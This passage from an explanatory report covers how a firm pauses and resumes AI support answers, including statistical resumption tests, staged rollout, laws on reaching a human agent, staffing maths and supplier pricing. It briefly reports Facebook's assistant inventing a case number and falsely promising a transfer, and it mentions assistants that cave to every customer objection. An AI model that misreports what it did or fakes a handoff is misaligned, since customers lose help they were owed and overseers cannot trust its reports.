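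An owner can also leave a pause in place indefinitely, since a wrong answer after the return would usually embarrass them more than a slightly longer queue. NIST suggests considering how long each containment measure should last. Its examples are an emergency workaround that must be removed within hours, a temporary one that must be removed within two weeks, and a permanent solution. The example firm could set a review date two weeks ahead. On that date the owner either approves a return, extends the pause with a written reason and a new date, or proposes permanent human-only routing and justifies it on its merits. The pause should not end automatically on that date, because the answers would then return without anyone's approval.

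Too many pauses can also be a problem. CSIRO warns that repeatedly switching an AI component on and off can disrupt a system that works in near real time. Some agents may pause a topic because they distrust the assistant, or because a customer insisted that a correct answer was wrong. The firm should count needless pauses and look for patterns, such as an unclear policy page that keeps confusing agents. If half of the pauses are needless, that may still be a good result, since a refund pause at the example firm is worth making even if there is only a 4% chance that it is needed.

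Teams need to practice all of these arrangements. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends quarterly exercises in which teams talk through an incident, and drills that measure response times. On a quiet morning, the example firm could ask an agent to pause billing answers and time how long it takes for automated billing replies to stop. The firm will also learn whether the deputy knows they have that role.

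### The resumption test

The resumption test is the set of checks an assistant must pass before automated answers return. It must show that the assistant's error rate is now below the maximum the firm can accept.

Let e be the assistant's true error rate, and suppose it answers n independent test questions without a mistake. The probability of such a clean run is

(1 − e)ⁿ

The firm wants a test that an assistant with an unacceptable error rate would pass no more than 5% of the time. It therefore needs

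(1 − e)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

which is the same as

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − e).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − e) is close to −e for small error rates, so n has to be about 3/e. If the assistant answers n questions without an error, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that its error rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

The exact formula gives these figures for the escalation thresholds calculated earlier:

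| Topic and assumption about people | Threshold | Highest acceptable error rate | Clean answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing, people wrong 2% of the time | 94% | 6% | 49 |
| Billing, people always right | 96% | 4% | 74 |
| Legal, people wrong 2% of the time | 97.6% | 2.4% | 124 |
| Legal, people always right | 99.6% | 0.4% | 748 |

A firm that has measured its own agents' mistakes can therefore use a much shorter test. The difference is largest for legal questions, because the example firm receives only 200 legal, security and safety conversations a month. Collecting 748 recent ones would take nearly four months, even if all were suitable. Collecting 124 would take less than three weeks.

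A clean run is a hard test even for a good assistant. One that is right 99% of the time has only a 48% chance of answering 74 questions without a mistake. The firm can allow a few mistakes if it asks more questions. For a 4% limit, the figures are:

| Mistakes allowed | Questions needed | Chance that a 99% accurate assistant passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74 | 48% |
| 1 | 117 | 67% |
| 2 | 156 | 79% |

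The longer test is usually worth the effort for billing questions, where wrongly failing a good assistant means another round of work and more days of human-only routing.

The firm has to choose how many questions to ask and how many mistakes to allow before it sees any results. An assistant that is wrong 4% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing a single 74-question test, but a 22% chance of passing at least one of five. After a failure, the team should look for the cause, repair it and test again with new questions, because passing the old ones, which it used to make the repair, proves little.

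The grading also has to be accurate. If graders notice only 60% of wrong answers, finding no errors in 74 answers shows only that the error rate is below about 6.7% (4% ÷ 0.6). Graders should therefore check each answer against the account records and the current policy, and they should have more time for each answer than a reviewer has for an ordinary draft.

### Why test questions have to resemble real ones

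The rule of three applies only to questions like the ones in the test. Earlier, the example firm's assistant answered 99% of invoice requests and 79% of refund disputes correctly. If an engineer builds the test from 74 invoice requests because they are easy to grade, the assistant has a 48% chance of a perfect score. With that score, it would return to answering refund disputes and get about one in five wrong.

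The safest source of test questions is a random sample of recent customer messages on the paused topic, with misspellings and missing details left in. Questions written by the team that made the repair tend to be easier than real ones because they are clear, complete and close to the wording of the policy page. If refund disputes caused the incident, the firm should give them a separate test that the assistant must pass.

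The questions also need to be independent. Seventy-four rewordings of "Can I get a refund for a double charge?" mostly test one piece of knowledge, so the assistant will probably get nearly all of them right or nearly all wrong. Replays of the original conversation have the same limitation, so the team should run them to confirm the repair but not count them towards the 74.

Some mistakes appear only when the customer replies. CXM points out that most quality checks test whether the assistant's first answer is right, and fewer test how it responds when the customer disputes that answer. When a customer disputes a price, the assistant should check the price record again, or hand the conversation to a person if it cannot. Some test conversations should therefore continue past the first answer. The customer should be right to object in some of these and wrong in others, because an assistant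 that gives way to every objection is as unreliable as one that never does.

For account access, the firm must also attack the repaired system and confirm that the attacks fail, because it can learn little about new attackers from past questions.

### Returning in stages

The test measures only how well the assistant handles old questions. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends restoring service in phases, with closer monitoring than usual. A sensible order for a support assistant is to write only drafts at first, then answer a small share of customers, then answer everyone, with the owner's approval before each step.

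In the drafts stage, the assistant writes an answer to each new billing question, but a person decides what to send. This tests the assistant on questions customers are asking now, including any about the incident. With 40 billing questions a day, the example firm would have 74 drafts within two days. A separate grader should compare the drafts with the correct answers, because the people clearing the queue will miss some errors.

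The firm can then let the assistant answer a random 10% of billing questions, about four a day. The questions must be chosen at random because short ones, or those that arrive on weekday mornings, may be easier than the rest. Suppose the test underestimated the assistant's error rate, which is really 5%. In a week the assistant would answer 28 questions and make one or two mistakes, costing about $280. If somebody checks every answer, the firm has a 76% chance of finding at least one of these mistakes. If the assistant had gone straight back to answering every billing question, it would have made about 14 mistakes that week, costing $2,800.

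The firm gathers evidence slowly when the assistant handles only a small share of conversations. Collecting 74 answers takes 19 days at four conversations a day and eight days at ten a day. A smaller share is better when each error does serious harm, and a larger share is better when the assistant has already done well on a long test.

Some incidents do not need every stage. If one page was wrong, and the assistant now quotes the corrected version in every replay and passes the test, a day of drafts may be enough. An unexplained fault or a change of model needs the full sequence, because the team cannot be sure which other answers it has affected.

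Before the first stage, the owner should write down what would send the assistant back a step, such as one more mention of the seven-day limit or two serious errors in a week, so that nobody has to argue later about whether a mistake was bad enough. Any agent who sees the old error again can still pause the topic without waiting for the owner.

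## Laws that require a person to be reachable

A firm that gives some questions to human agents by choice may also have to provide a person by law. Recent laws and proposals impose three different duties, which are easy to confuse. For a customer of the example firm with a billing problem, they work like this:

- The duty to let a customer reach a person applies when the customer asks for one, whether or not the assistant's answer was right.
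- The duty to have a person reconsider a decision applies when software alone has decided something important, such as closing the customer's account.
- The duty to keep a person overseeing the system applies even if no customer ever complains. It concerns how companies build and run the software.

### California's AB 1609

Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1609 on 28 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue nationally, and protects customers whose account address is in California. The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) reproduces, sets these requirements:

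- During business hours, every channel on which the business serves customers must offer a simple way to ask for a person, such as a menu option or a commonly understood command.
- The business must make a good-faith effort to connect the customer within 15 minutes of the request, or to offer a specific appointment within one business day.
- After that connection, it must make a good-faith effort to keep each wait under 15 minutes and all holds and queues under an hour in total.
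- It may not claim that a chatbot is human, and must disclose that it is a chatbot if a reasonable person would probably be misled.

A business meets the good-faith requirement if it uses "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" designed to meet the limits. A business that staffs sensibly but misses the 15-minute limit on an unusually busy morning has therefore not broken the law. The law also excuses failures caused by emergencies, outages and other unforeseen events beyond the business's control.

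Requests by email, web form or voicemail do not start the 15-minute clock. The law exempts credit bureaus, hospitals' communications about care and billing, channels used only between businesses, and telecom and water services that comply with certain state rules. It also does not cover services with a free option.

A business does not have to add a phone line or other channel it did not offer on 1 January 2027. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* gives the date for phone lines as 1 January 2026, which appeared in an earlier version of the bill.

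Only public prosecutors can enforce AB 1609, but an article in the National Law Review warns that customers may use a violation as the basis for a claim under California's Unfair Competition Law. Penalties under AB 1609 are up to $5,000 for the first violation and $10,000 for each later one. The text does not specify whether each ignored customer counts as a separate violation. For a business that made no effort to answer 200 requests in a day, the maximum would be $5,000 if they counted as one violation and $1,995,000 if they counted as 200.

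Legislators weakened the bill considerably as they amended it. Its author, Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur, announced it in January with a five-minute limit (Office of Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur, 2026). Later versions raised the limit to 15 minutes and then added the appointment option (CalMatters, *AB 1609*, 2026). Legislators also dropped a mandatory complaints process for customers who could not reach anyone.

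### New York City's proposed rule

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed a rule on 20 October 2026. It would cover telephone menus and simple scripted chatbots as well as AI, and may apply to businesses outside the city that serve its residents.

The rule would treat three practices as deceptive and unconscionable, according to Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026):

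- not telling customers promptly that they are dealing with an automated system;
- advertising customer service while "repeatedly and unreasonably" sending people to useless menus or giving them irrelevant or wrong information;
- providing neither a single-step transfer to a person nor, when nobody is available, instructions for getting human help another way.

Customers could request the transfer through a button, a menu option or a voice command. Infobae's *Nueva York propone frenar los “bucles sin salida”* (2026) reports that they would not have to justify their request or go through more automated steps first. The proposal sets no time limit. If the queue is unreasonably long, the business could offer an alternative, such as an email address or a way to leave a message with a stated response time.

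Businesses would have to record whether each automated conversation offered a transfer, whether the customer used it and what happened next, and keep these records for three years. The records could expose a false promise like the one Facebook's assistant made when it invented a case number, because they would show that the customer was never transferred or placed in a queue.

Civil penalties would be $525 for a first violation, $1,050 for a second and $3,500 for later ones. Infobae, citing Bloomberg Law, reports that the rule would not apply to businesses under federal jurisdiction, such as airlines and national banks. But National Law Review's *New York City Proposes Sweeping Rules for Automated Customer Service Systems* leaves open whether it would apply to banks.

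The rule has no effective date. Lawyers' summaries give different dates for the public hearing, 19 November in one and 18 December in another. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) still described the rule as a proposal on 26 November.

### Spain and the European Union

Spain's Law 10/2025, of 26 December 2025, covers customer service at large companies and at providers of basic services such as electricity, water and telecoms. They may not serve customers only through automated systems, and callers can ask for a person. The target is for 95% of these calls to be answered in under three minutes on average, compared with California's 15 minutes. The law took effect on 28 December 2025 and gave companies a year to adapt.

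EU-wide rules are narrower. Directive 2023/2673, on financial services sold at a distance, has applied since 19 June 2026 through national laws. If a bank or insurer uses online tools, such as a chatbot, to explain a contract, the customer can ask for a person before signing, and after signing only "in justified cases". The person must speak the language the firm used for the customer's pre-contractual information.

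For other products, EU consumers have had no general right to demand human contact, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy, although a business cannot make a chatbot its only contact channel. On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, a wide-ranging consumer protection law that would close this gap.

Cyprus Mail's *EU to ban misleading online sales tactics and subscription traps* (2026) describes the proposal as a right to communicate with a human in customer service. According to William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), Article 25 gives this right only to customers who already have a contract and ask for a person, and only where other means are ineffective. Someone comparing subscription plans before signing up would not qualify. A subscriber would probably qualify if the assistant had failed to resolve a double charge, though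 the business could argue that its help page or complaint form was still effective.

The summaries of the proposal published so far contain little that would settle such an argument, and its wording may change. The proposal was still at the start of the EU's legislative process in early December, and its rules would not apply until 12 months after entering into force. The Commission could impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover in widespread cross-border cases.

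The act could also limit stronger national laws. Legal 500's *Dark Patterns, Free Trials And Cancel Buttons* (2026) explains that it would set all the rules within its scope and let member states go further only in narrow areas. Whether Spain could keep its three-minute target for consumers would depend on how the final text defines that scope.

### Having a person reconsider a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that software makes alone if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way.

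A company may still make these decisions when a contract with the person makes it necessary, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their view, contest the result and have a human intervene. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

Most support answers are outside Article 22. An assistant that misstates a seven-day refund limit has not decided anything about the customer. Refusing a $30 refund is a decision, but probably not one significant enough to be covered. Refusing someone credit, or closing an account they rely on to earn a living, could well be significant enough.

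A decision can still fall under the article when an employee is involved. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score automatically can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. European data protection authorities say that human involvement must be meaningful and come from somebody with the authority and competence to change the decision. A reviewer who approves every account closure in five seconds would probably not meet that standard.

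In November 2025, the Commission proposed rewording Article 22, partly to make it easier to use automated decisions for contracts, but the change does not appear to have become law. The United Kingdom has replaced its version with looser rules, but people can still ask for human intervention in significant automated decisions.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms cannot decide a user's complaint about a suspended account or removed post solely by automated means. Qualified staff must supervise the process. Small platforms are generally exempt.

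### Overseeing the system

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for faults, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

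Even for high-risk systems, Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve every output. It usually requires two people to confirm an identification made by remote biometric software, which recognises people at a distance from their faces or other features, but it has no such rule for written answers. A company could comply without forced human review if it had good monitoring and a working way to intervene.

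These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Even then, Article 14 will not cover most support assistants, because ordinary customer service is not on the list of high-risk uses. The list includes assessing people's creditworthiness, pricing life and health insurance, deciding on public benefits and sorting emergency calls. If a bank's chat window both explains fees and assesses whether customers can have a loan, usually only the loan assessment would be on the list, so the bank has to examine what each part does.

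Goodwin's *A New Era of Digital Fairness* (2025) notes that customer-service assistants face minimal obligations under the act. The main one is to tell people they are dealing with AI unless this is obvious.

### The case against fixed time limits

The California Chamber of Commerce led the opposition to AB 1609 with banks, insurers and technology groups. In its June letter, CalChamber (2026) argued that rigid limits push agents to put speed before care, which raises stress, errors and security risks. It also said the limits make it harder to deal with urgent cases first.

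The law sets the same 15-minute limit for requests to speak to a person, urgent or not. However, the final text lets a business put urgent requests first, which answers much of the objection about them. If a stranger has taken over one customer's account and another customer needs an invoice, the business can help the first at once and offer the second an appointment the next day.

The worry about rushed agents is plausible, since managers anxious about a legal limit may reward short calls. The letter gives no figures for how large the effect would be. A business can reduce the pressure by offering more appointments at busy times instead of telling agents to hurry.

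CalChamber also objected to treating the phone as better than digital channels. It said online tools may be more efficient for verifying accounts, which often requires documents and further security checks. Clorox's allegations about its outsourced help desk strengthen this concern.

The final law requires a business to connect the customer with an agent, but not to change an account over the phone. The agent can send the customer to a secure page to prove their identity. A company that serves customers only by chat can also meet the requirement by chat. The limits on later waits may be harder to meet, because a fraud specialist may not be available within an hour. CalChamber had asked for confirmation that callbacks would count in such cases. The final text allows an appointment in place of the first connection, but doesn't specify whether making an appointment also stops later waiting time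 from counting toward the limits.

The letter also raised the question of whether any live representative will do or whether the customer must reach somebody who can solve the problem, which the law leaves partly open. The statute defines an agent broadly and does not require any particular skill or authority. Adam Levitin, a law professor at Georgetown University, similarly questions whether New York's proposal will help customers if the people they reach must follow scripts or lack authority, and warns that the cost of compliance may raise prices. Allowing agents who cannot solve the problem is a serious weakness, because a business could meet the time limit with someone who only reads out the refund page.

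Business groups also object to the rules' scope. The Business Software Alliance's *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer service chatbots* (2026) points out that the exemption for business customers depends on the channel they use. An employee who contacts a software supplier through a dedicated business line is outside the law, but may be covered when asking the same question through a portal shared with consumers. The alliance wanted an exemption based on the purpose of the purchase, which seems a better fit for a consumer law.

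In New York, Steven Fulop of the business group Partnership for New York City asked how anyone would decide whether a chatbot had solved a problem. This objection is strongest against the ban on repeated irrelevant or wrong answers, because someone has to judge the content of those answers. It is weaker against the single-step transfer requirement, which an inspector can check by pressing the button.

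DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a European technology trade association, told the Commission that new rules are unnecessary because existing law already guarantees human oversight where automation is involved. There is still a case for a right to human contact, because Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to significant decisions, and Article 14 of the AI Act lets someone oversee a system without speaking to a customer.

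Supporters of AB 1609 argue that customers lose hours to chatbots that repeat themselves and phone lines that keep them on hold. A district of the Communications Workers of America, a union with an interest in protecting support jobs, sponsored the bill. California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026) quotes one company's survey of 594 consumers, in which 81% preferred waiting at least a minute for a person to using an AI assistant immediately. Only 16% of those who preferred to wait said they would wait 11 minutes or more, so even a business that meets the 15-minute limit may lose many of the customers the limit is meant to help.

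### What a firm's routing rule still has to do

These rights to human contact apply only when the customer asks, and they let the assistant answer first. The Senate committee says that AB 1609 "doesn't prohibit customer service chatbots". The rights have the same weakness as handoff on request, because customers who believe a wrong answer do not ask for a person. A business could follow every rule on human contact while its assistant turned away customers who were owed refunds. The business might be liable for the wrong answers, but liability would help those customers only after they had been harmed.

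Some laws forbid particular uses of AI. Illinois has barred AI from providing therapy since August 2025, with limited exceptions for administrative and other support to licensed professionals. No law described here generally forbids assistants from answering questions about refunds, contracts or passwords, so a firm that wants people to handle these questions has to write its own rule.

Even a firm with human-only routing may have to change how it treats requests for a person. Under AB 1609, the 15-minute limit starts when the customer asks for a person. If the router sends a customer who hasn't asked to the billing queue, the limit doesn't apply until that customer types "agent". The firm should give customers the same expected wait whether or not they ask, since those who ask may simply know more about the law.

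When a customer with a routine question types "agent", Fin adds a step by offering a transfer first. This may be acceptable in California, where the law requires a simple way to request a person. It would probably not count as a single-step transfer under New York's proposal, so a business there would have to change the setting or add a button that transfers the customer immediately.

If a large business pauses automated billing answers, more customers will wait for agents, and some may wait longer than the 15-minute limit. AB 1609 excuses technology outages and unforeseen events but does not specify whether a deliberate pause counts. The business would be unwise to turn a faulty assistant back on just to meet the limit. It can offer appointments, and a written plan for handling the extra conversations would help show good faith.

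The rights also give little protection outside working hours. California's duty to provide an agent applies during business hours, and New York's proposal would let a business with nobody available tell customers how to get help later. A customer who writes in distress at 2 a.m. would still depend on the firm's own emergency message.

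## Staffing, waiting times and cost

A rule that sends a question to a person works only if somebody is free to answer it. The example firm must decide how many agents to employ for its 2,000 high-risk conversations a month, and who will help if it has to switch off the assistant.

### What a human answer costs

The $8 handling cost used so far covers 15 minutes of an agent's time at $32 an hour. Suppose the conversation takes 12 of those minutes and the agent spends the other 3 waiting for the next customer. Without this idle time, nearly every customer would have to queue.

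Training adds to the cost. If a new agent spends two weeks learning the policies and the payment system, the firm pays $2,560 before the agent handles any conversations. Spread over a year at 500 conversations a month, that is about 43 cents per conversation, or more if the agent leaves sooner.

Delays mostly hurt customers, who lose time and may come to harm while they wait. Little of this appears in the support budget, so a manager judged on that budget has a reason to hire too few agents.

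### Published costs per contact

Sacra's *AI support moves to per-resolution pricing* puts the cost of a case at about $10 to $15 when a person handles it and $0.99 to $1.50 when it is automated. The figure for people is weak evidence because it is a round range with no stated source, and Sacra publishes research for investors.

The comparison also overstates the assistant's cost advantage, because the automated figure covers only the supplier's fee. Clark, in *Will AI Cost More Than Offshore Human Agents in Customer Service?*, points out that a company also pays for the systems that coordinate the model, search documents and control what the model does. People also tend to get the harder cases, which take longer.

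Suppliers' list prices are more dependable, at least as a record of what suppliers charge. Intercom charges $1.99 per outcome on the phone, twice its price for chat and email. Salesforce's *Agentforce Pricing* lists $2 per conversation. Both companies benefit if buyers compare these prices with a human agent's wages and ignore everything else.

Gartner (2026) predicts that the cost per resolution for generative AI will exceed $3 by 2030, more than many offshore human agents cost. It expects data centres to become more expensive, suppliers to stop subsidising growth, and harder tasks to use more computing. Gartner sells advice to customer service managers, who may want more of it if they expect costs to rise.

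Sabio Group, which works in the industry and has an interest in the answer, disputes the forecast. According to Customer Service Manager's *Gartner’s AI Cost Prediction Is Wrong*, the company blames failed partnerships, in which suppliers charge by consumption and clients consume more than they expected, rather than the technology.

Automating the example firm's 8,000 routine conversations would cost $24,000 a month even at $3 each, compared with $51,200 if people spent 12 minutes on each. A company whose offshore agents resolve a question for $2.50 might find people cheaper.

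### How many agents keep the wait short

Managers often estimate waiting times with the Erlang C formula, which comes from Agner Krarup Erlang's work on telephone exchanges in the early twentieth century. It starts from the load, a, the number of agents who would be busy if no time were lost between conversations.

Suppose the firm's 2,000 high-risk conversations arrive during 160 open hours a month. That is 12.5 an hour, and each takes 12 minutes, or 0.2 hours, so

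a = 12.5 × 0.2 = 2.5.

Two agents could never keep up. With N agents, where N is greater than a, the probability that a customer has to queue is

Q = X / (S + X)

where

X = (aᴺ / N!) × N / (N − a)

S = 1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᴺ⁻¹/(N − 1)!

For three agents, S is 6.625 and X is 15.625, so Q is 70%. If t is the handling time in minutes, the mean wait, counting customers who do not wait at all, is

Q × t / (N − a) = 0.70 × 12 / 0.5 ≈ 17 minutes.

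The share of customers who wait longer than m minutes is Q × e^(−(N − a) × m / t). By this formula, 38% of customers wait longer than 15 minutes, the limit in California's AB 1609.

| Agents | Share of time busy | Mean wait | Customers waiting over 15 minutes | Agents' pay per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 83% | 17 minutes | 38% | $7.68 |
| 4 | 63% | 2.6 minutes | 5% | $10.24 |
| 5 | 50% | 38 seconds | 0.6% | $12.80 |

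The fourth agent costs $5,120 a month and saves customers about 475 hours of waiting, or roughly $11 per hour saved. A fifth would cost the same but save only another 64 hours, at about $80 each. Four agents therefore seem sensible for this firm, unless its customers' time is worth very little or delay does them serious harm.

The $8 handling cost is close to the cost with three agents, so it corresponds to a 17-minute wait. With four agents, the cost rises to $10.24 and the escalation threshold for billing falls from 96% to about 95%.

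If only a few customers are in urgent trouble, the firm can help them without hiring anyone by moving them to the front of the queue. With three agents, a customer at the front waits about three minutes on average, because one of the agents will usually finish a conversation soon. This requires the system to recognise urgent messages, and other customers wait slightly longer.

### What the formula leaves out

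Erlang C assumes that customers arrive at random but at a steady average rate, that nobody gives up waiting, and that any agent can take any conversation. It also assumes that handling times vary in a particular way, with many short conversations and a few long ones. The calculation above does not account for misrouting.

Customers write in more often at some times than at others. If 25 an hour write during the first two hours of a Monday and four agents can help only 20 an hour, about ten customers will be waiting at the end of those two hours. The last of them will wait half an hour, although the average wait for the month may still be short. A firm should therefore calculate its staffing separately for busy and quiet hours.

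Customers who give up shorten the queue for everyone else. In the survey quoted by California's Senate committee, most people who preferred to wait for a person would not wait 11 minutes. A firm with three agents might therefore record an average wait shorter than 17 minutes, but only because some customers left without help. Some of them will come back with the same problem.

Misrouting increases waiting times proportionally more than it increases the workload. With the router described earlier, people receive 2,340 conversations instead of 2,000. If the extra ones also take 12 minutes each, the mean wait with four agents doubles to about five minutes. Three agents would be busy 98% of the time, and the wait would eventually climb above two hours.

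Gartner also predicts that rules on AI will increase the volume of work that human agents handle by 30% by 2028, as more customers use their right to a person. At the example firm, a 30% increase would raise the mean wait with four agents from 2.6 minutes to about ten, and adding a fifth agent would bring it back to two. The increase may not happen, but a firm should leave room for growth when it plans its staffing.

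### If the whole assistant stops

Suppose the firm finds a fault that could affect any answer and switches off the assistant. All 10,000 monthly conversations then go to people, which is 62.5 an hour. Four agents can handle 20 an hour, so the queue grows by 42.5 an hour, and about 340 customers are waiting after eight hours. The last of them will wait 17 working hours, or just over two working days.

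If the assistant returned the next morning but the firm left the waiting customers to its agents, they would need nearly six working days to clear the queue. They could take only 7.5 of those customers an hour on top of the normal high-risk work.

The firm can limit the damage by having agents answer high-risk questions first. Those customers would then wait about eight minutes on average, because every agent is always busy and has to finish a conversation before taking the next. The customers still waiting at the end of the day would all have routine questions, which the repaired assistant could answer. In the meantime, the holding message can link to the help pages, unless those pages caused the fault.

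The firm would need at least 13 agents to keep up with all 10,000 conversations, and 14 would keep the mean wait to about five minutes. Keeping ten more agents on standby would cost $51,200 a month, the same as having people answer every routine question, so the firm would save nothing in wages by using an assistant.

### Keeping people in reserve

Pausing one topic requires a much smaller reserve of staff than a broader pause, and can mean borrowing one colleague instead of ten. Suppose the fault affects only questions about exporting data, and customers ask 800 of these a month. If the firm pauses that topic, the mean wait with four agents rises from 2.6 minutes to about 18. Adding a fifth agent reduces it to three minutes.

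The firm can cross-train staff from sales, training or product testing to answer customers during a pause. They do their usual jobs the rest of the time. Sending ten of them on a two-day course costs $5,120 at the agents' wage, plus the value of the work they miss.

Cross-training also shortens ordinary waits. Suppose the firm split its four agents into teams, with two for billing, one for account access and one for legal, security and safety questions. The average wait would be about 15 minutes for billing and 36 for account access, even though the agent on the third team would be free most of the time. The average wait across all three topics would be about 20 minutes, compared with 2.6 when every agent can take every question.

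Call-backs let agents contact customers later, in a quieter hour. They work well for a busy morning, since four agents have room for about 60 more conversations in a normal day. They cannot solve a full pause, which adds 400, because agents would not have time to make many of the promised calls and customers would be let down again.

An outsourcing supplier can provide more agents than the firm could borrow from its other teams, but usually only if the contract, logins and training are ready before the incident. The identity checks in the firm's software should cover these agents too. Outsourced agents who are still learning the refund policy may be most useful for routine questions, leaving the firm's own agents free for disputes.

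All of these people lose skill if they rarely handle a case. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that operators who take over only when automation fails get little practice, yet have to deal with the most difficult situations. At the example firm, even the regular agents would get out of practice at routine questions because the assistant answers them. The settings that customers ask about may also have moved by the time of a pause.

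Practice for the ten borrowed colleagues costs only $640 a month in total if each spends two hours a month answering customers, which is about ten conversations each. These conversations should include the paused or human-only topics the colleagues may have to cover.

However, if too many people share the rare questions, each sees too few of them. Four agents sharing 200 legal, security and safety conversations a month see about 50 each, while 14 agents would see only about 14 each. The firm could let everyone answer billing and access questions but keep the rarest topics with a few people, and ensure that the holidays of at least two of them never overlap.

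### Klarna

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, automated customer support and then changed course. Its assistant handled 2.3 million customer service chats in its first month, two-thirds of the total, according to CX Dive, a trade publication. Klarna claimed in 2024 that the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents (Fortune, 2024).

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality" (Fortune, 2025). He wanted customers always to be able to reach a person. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* describes a trial in which agents logged in from home in "an Uber-type of setup". Siemiatkowski hoped these agents would eventually replace the few thousand Klarna employed through other companies.

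Klarna told Fortune that it was still not replacing employees who left, apart from hiring freelance support agents. Its AI assistant continued to handle two-thirds of inquiries, and the company credited it with a 25% drop in repeat issues. Some reports nevertheless describe the hiring as Klarna rehiring the people it had replaced. Information Age, the magazine of Australia's professional body for computing, writes that Klarna rehired some of its human staff.

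Later in 2025, Siemiatkowski told investors that the assistant could do the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million, according to CX Dive. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, said that Klarna had "overpivoted" to AI. Klarna had an interest in reporting impressive figures because it had been preparing to sell shares to the public. The figures also don't measure how much quality fell or on which topics. The case suggests that a company can cut human support too far, but it is weaker evidence that a company should stop automating.

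A pool of people who log in when needed could also serve as a reserve during a pause. But freelancers can choose not to log in, so a firm that relies on them needs some who have agreed to be on call.

### Commonwealth Bank of Australia

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank announced that it would cut 45 customer service roles after introducing a voice bot. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to ITPro. The Finance Sector Union disputed this and complained to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. The union said that calls were rising and that managers were offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phone.

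The bank reversed the decision in August. It apologised and said its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations", Information Age reports. The 45 employees could keep their jobs, move to other roles in the bank or take redundancy.

Both sides had a stake in how the call figures were seen, and the public accounts do not settle which was right. But even the bank's figure gives little support for cutting 45 roles. If each employee worked a 38-hour week, the roles provided 1,710 hours, or 51 minutes for each of the 2,000 calls. If each call took 12 minutes, the saving would be 400 hours, or about 11 full-time jobs before allowing for idle time. The employees may have had other duties or taken unusually long calls, but a drop in calls does not translate directly into a drop in the number of staff needed.

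*CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot* (Crozier, 2025) reports that CBA's bot sorted incoming calls. Sorting can send callers to the right team sooner, but many still need to talk to a person. A company should measure how many hours of agents' time a bot saves over several busy and quiet periods before it cuts their jobs.

Commonwealth Bank kept its staff, but it also continues to develop and deploy AI. Its year-end report, *Our Approach to Adopting AI* (2025), describes how.

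### How suppliers charge for handoffs

A supplier's pricing can encourage or discourage handing conversations to people. Most of the suppliers described here charge for resolved problems, so a handoff is usually free. Sierra, which builds assistants for large companies, says on its outcome-based pricing page that there is no charge for an escalated case "in most cases".

Since 12 March 2026, Intercom has counted a handoff to a person as a successful outcome, and charged $0.99 for it, if the firm built the handoff into a Procedure (a set of steps for a particular task). Handoffs are still free when they result from a general escalation rule or a customer's request.

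Human-only routing costs more when the assistant first collects the facts. If a Procedure asks every billing customer for the date and amount of the payment, then hands the conversation to an agent, the example firm pays $1,188 a month for its 1,200 billing conversations. A general rule is free, but the agent starts with less information. At $32 an hour for the agent's time, the Procedure pays for itself if it saves just under two minutes per conversation.

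The new charge gives Intercom less reason to discourage handoffs, even though it looks like a penalty for them. The company now earns the same $0.99 whether a Procedure ends with an answer or a handoff to a person.

Salesforce (2025) added a price of $0.10 for each action the assistant takes, such as updating a record, alongside its price of $2 per conversation. The table shows what the firm would pay if the assistant started all 2,000 high-risk conversations and passed each one to a human agent. It assumes that Salesforce still charges the $2 when a person finishes the conversation.

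| Pricing | Charge for 2,000 handoffs |
|---|---|
| Intercom, general escalation rule | $0 |
| Intercom, handoff built into a Procedure | $1,980 |
| Zendesk, conversation finished by a person | $0 |
| Salesforce, $0.10 per action, two actions each | $400 |
| Salesforce, $2 per conversation | $4,000 |

With a flat price per conversation, the firm pays for both the assistant and the agent when a conversation passes from one to the other. That gives it a reason either to let the assistant try to finish the conversation or to send high-risk questions to people before the assistant joins. These sums are small compared with the $20,480 the firm pays four agents, so the firm should not use them to decide who answers a legal question.

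PYMNTS reports that Salesforce agreed in June 2026 to buy Fin, formerly called Intercom, for $3.6 billion. The two ways of charging may change again as a result.

Zendesk, another large supplier of support software, introduced new categories for conversations on 18 May 2026. A conversation that a person finishes is an "assisted escalation", which is free. If the assistant finishes the conversation and the customer does not follow up within 72 hours, a language model judges from the text whether the problem was solved. If the model judges that it was, Zendesk charges for the conversation as a "verified resolution". Otherwise the conversation is a "contained resolution", which is free.

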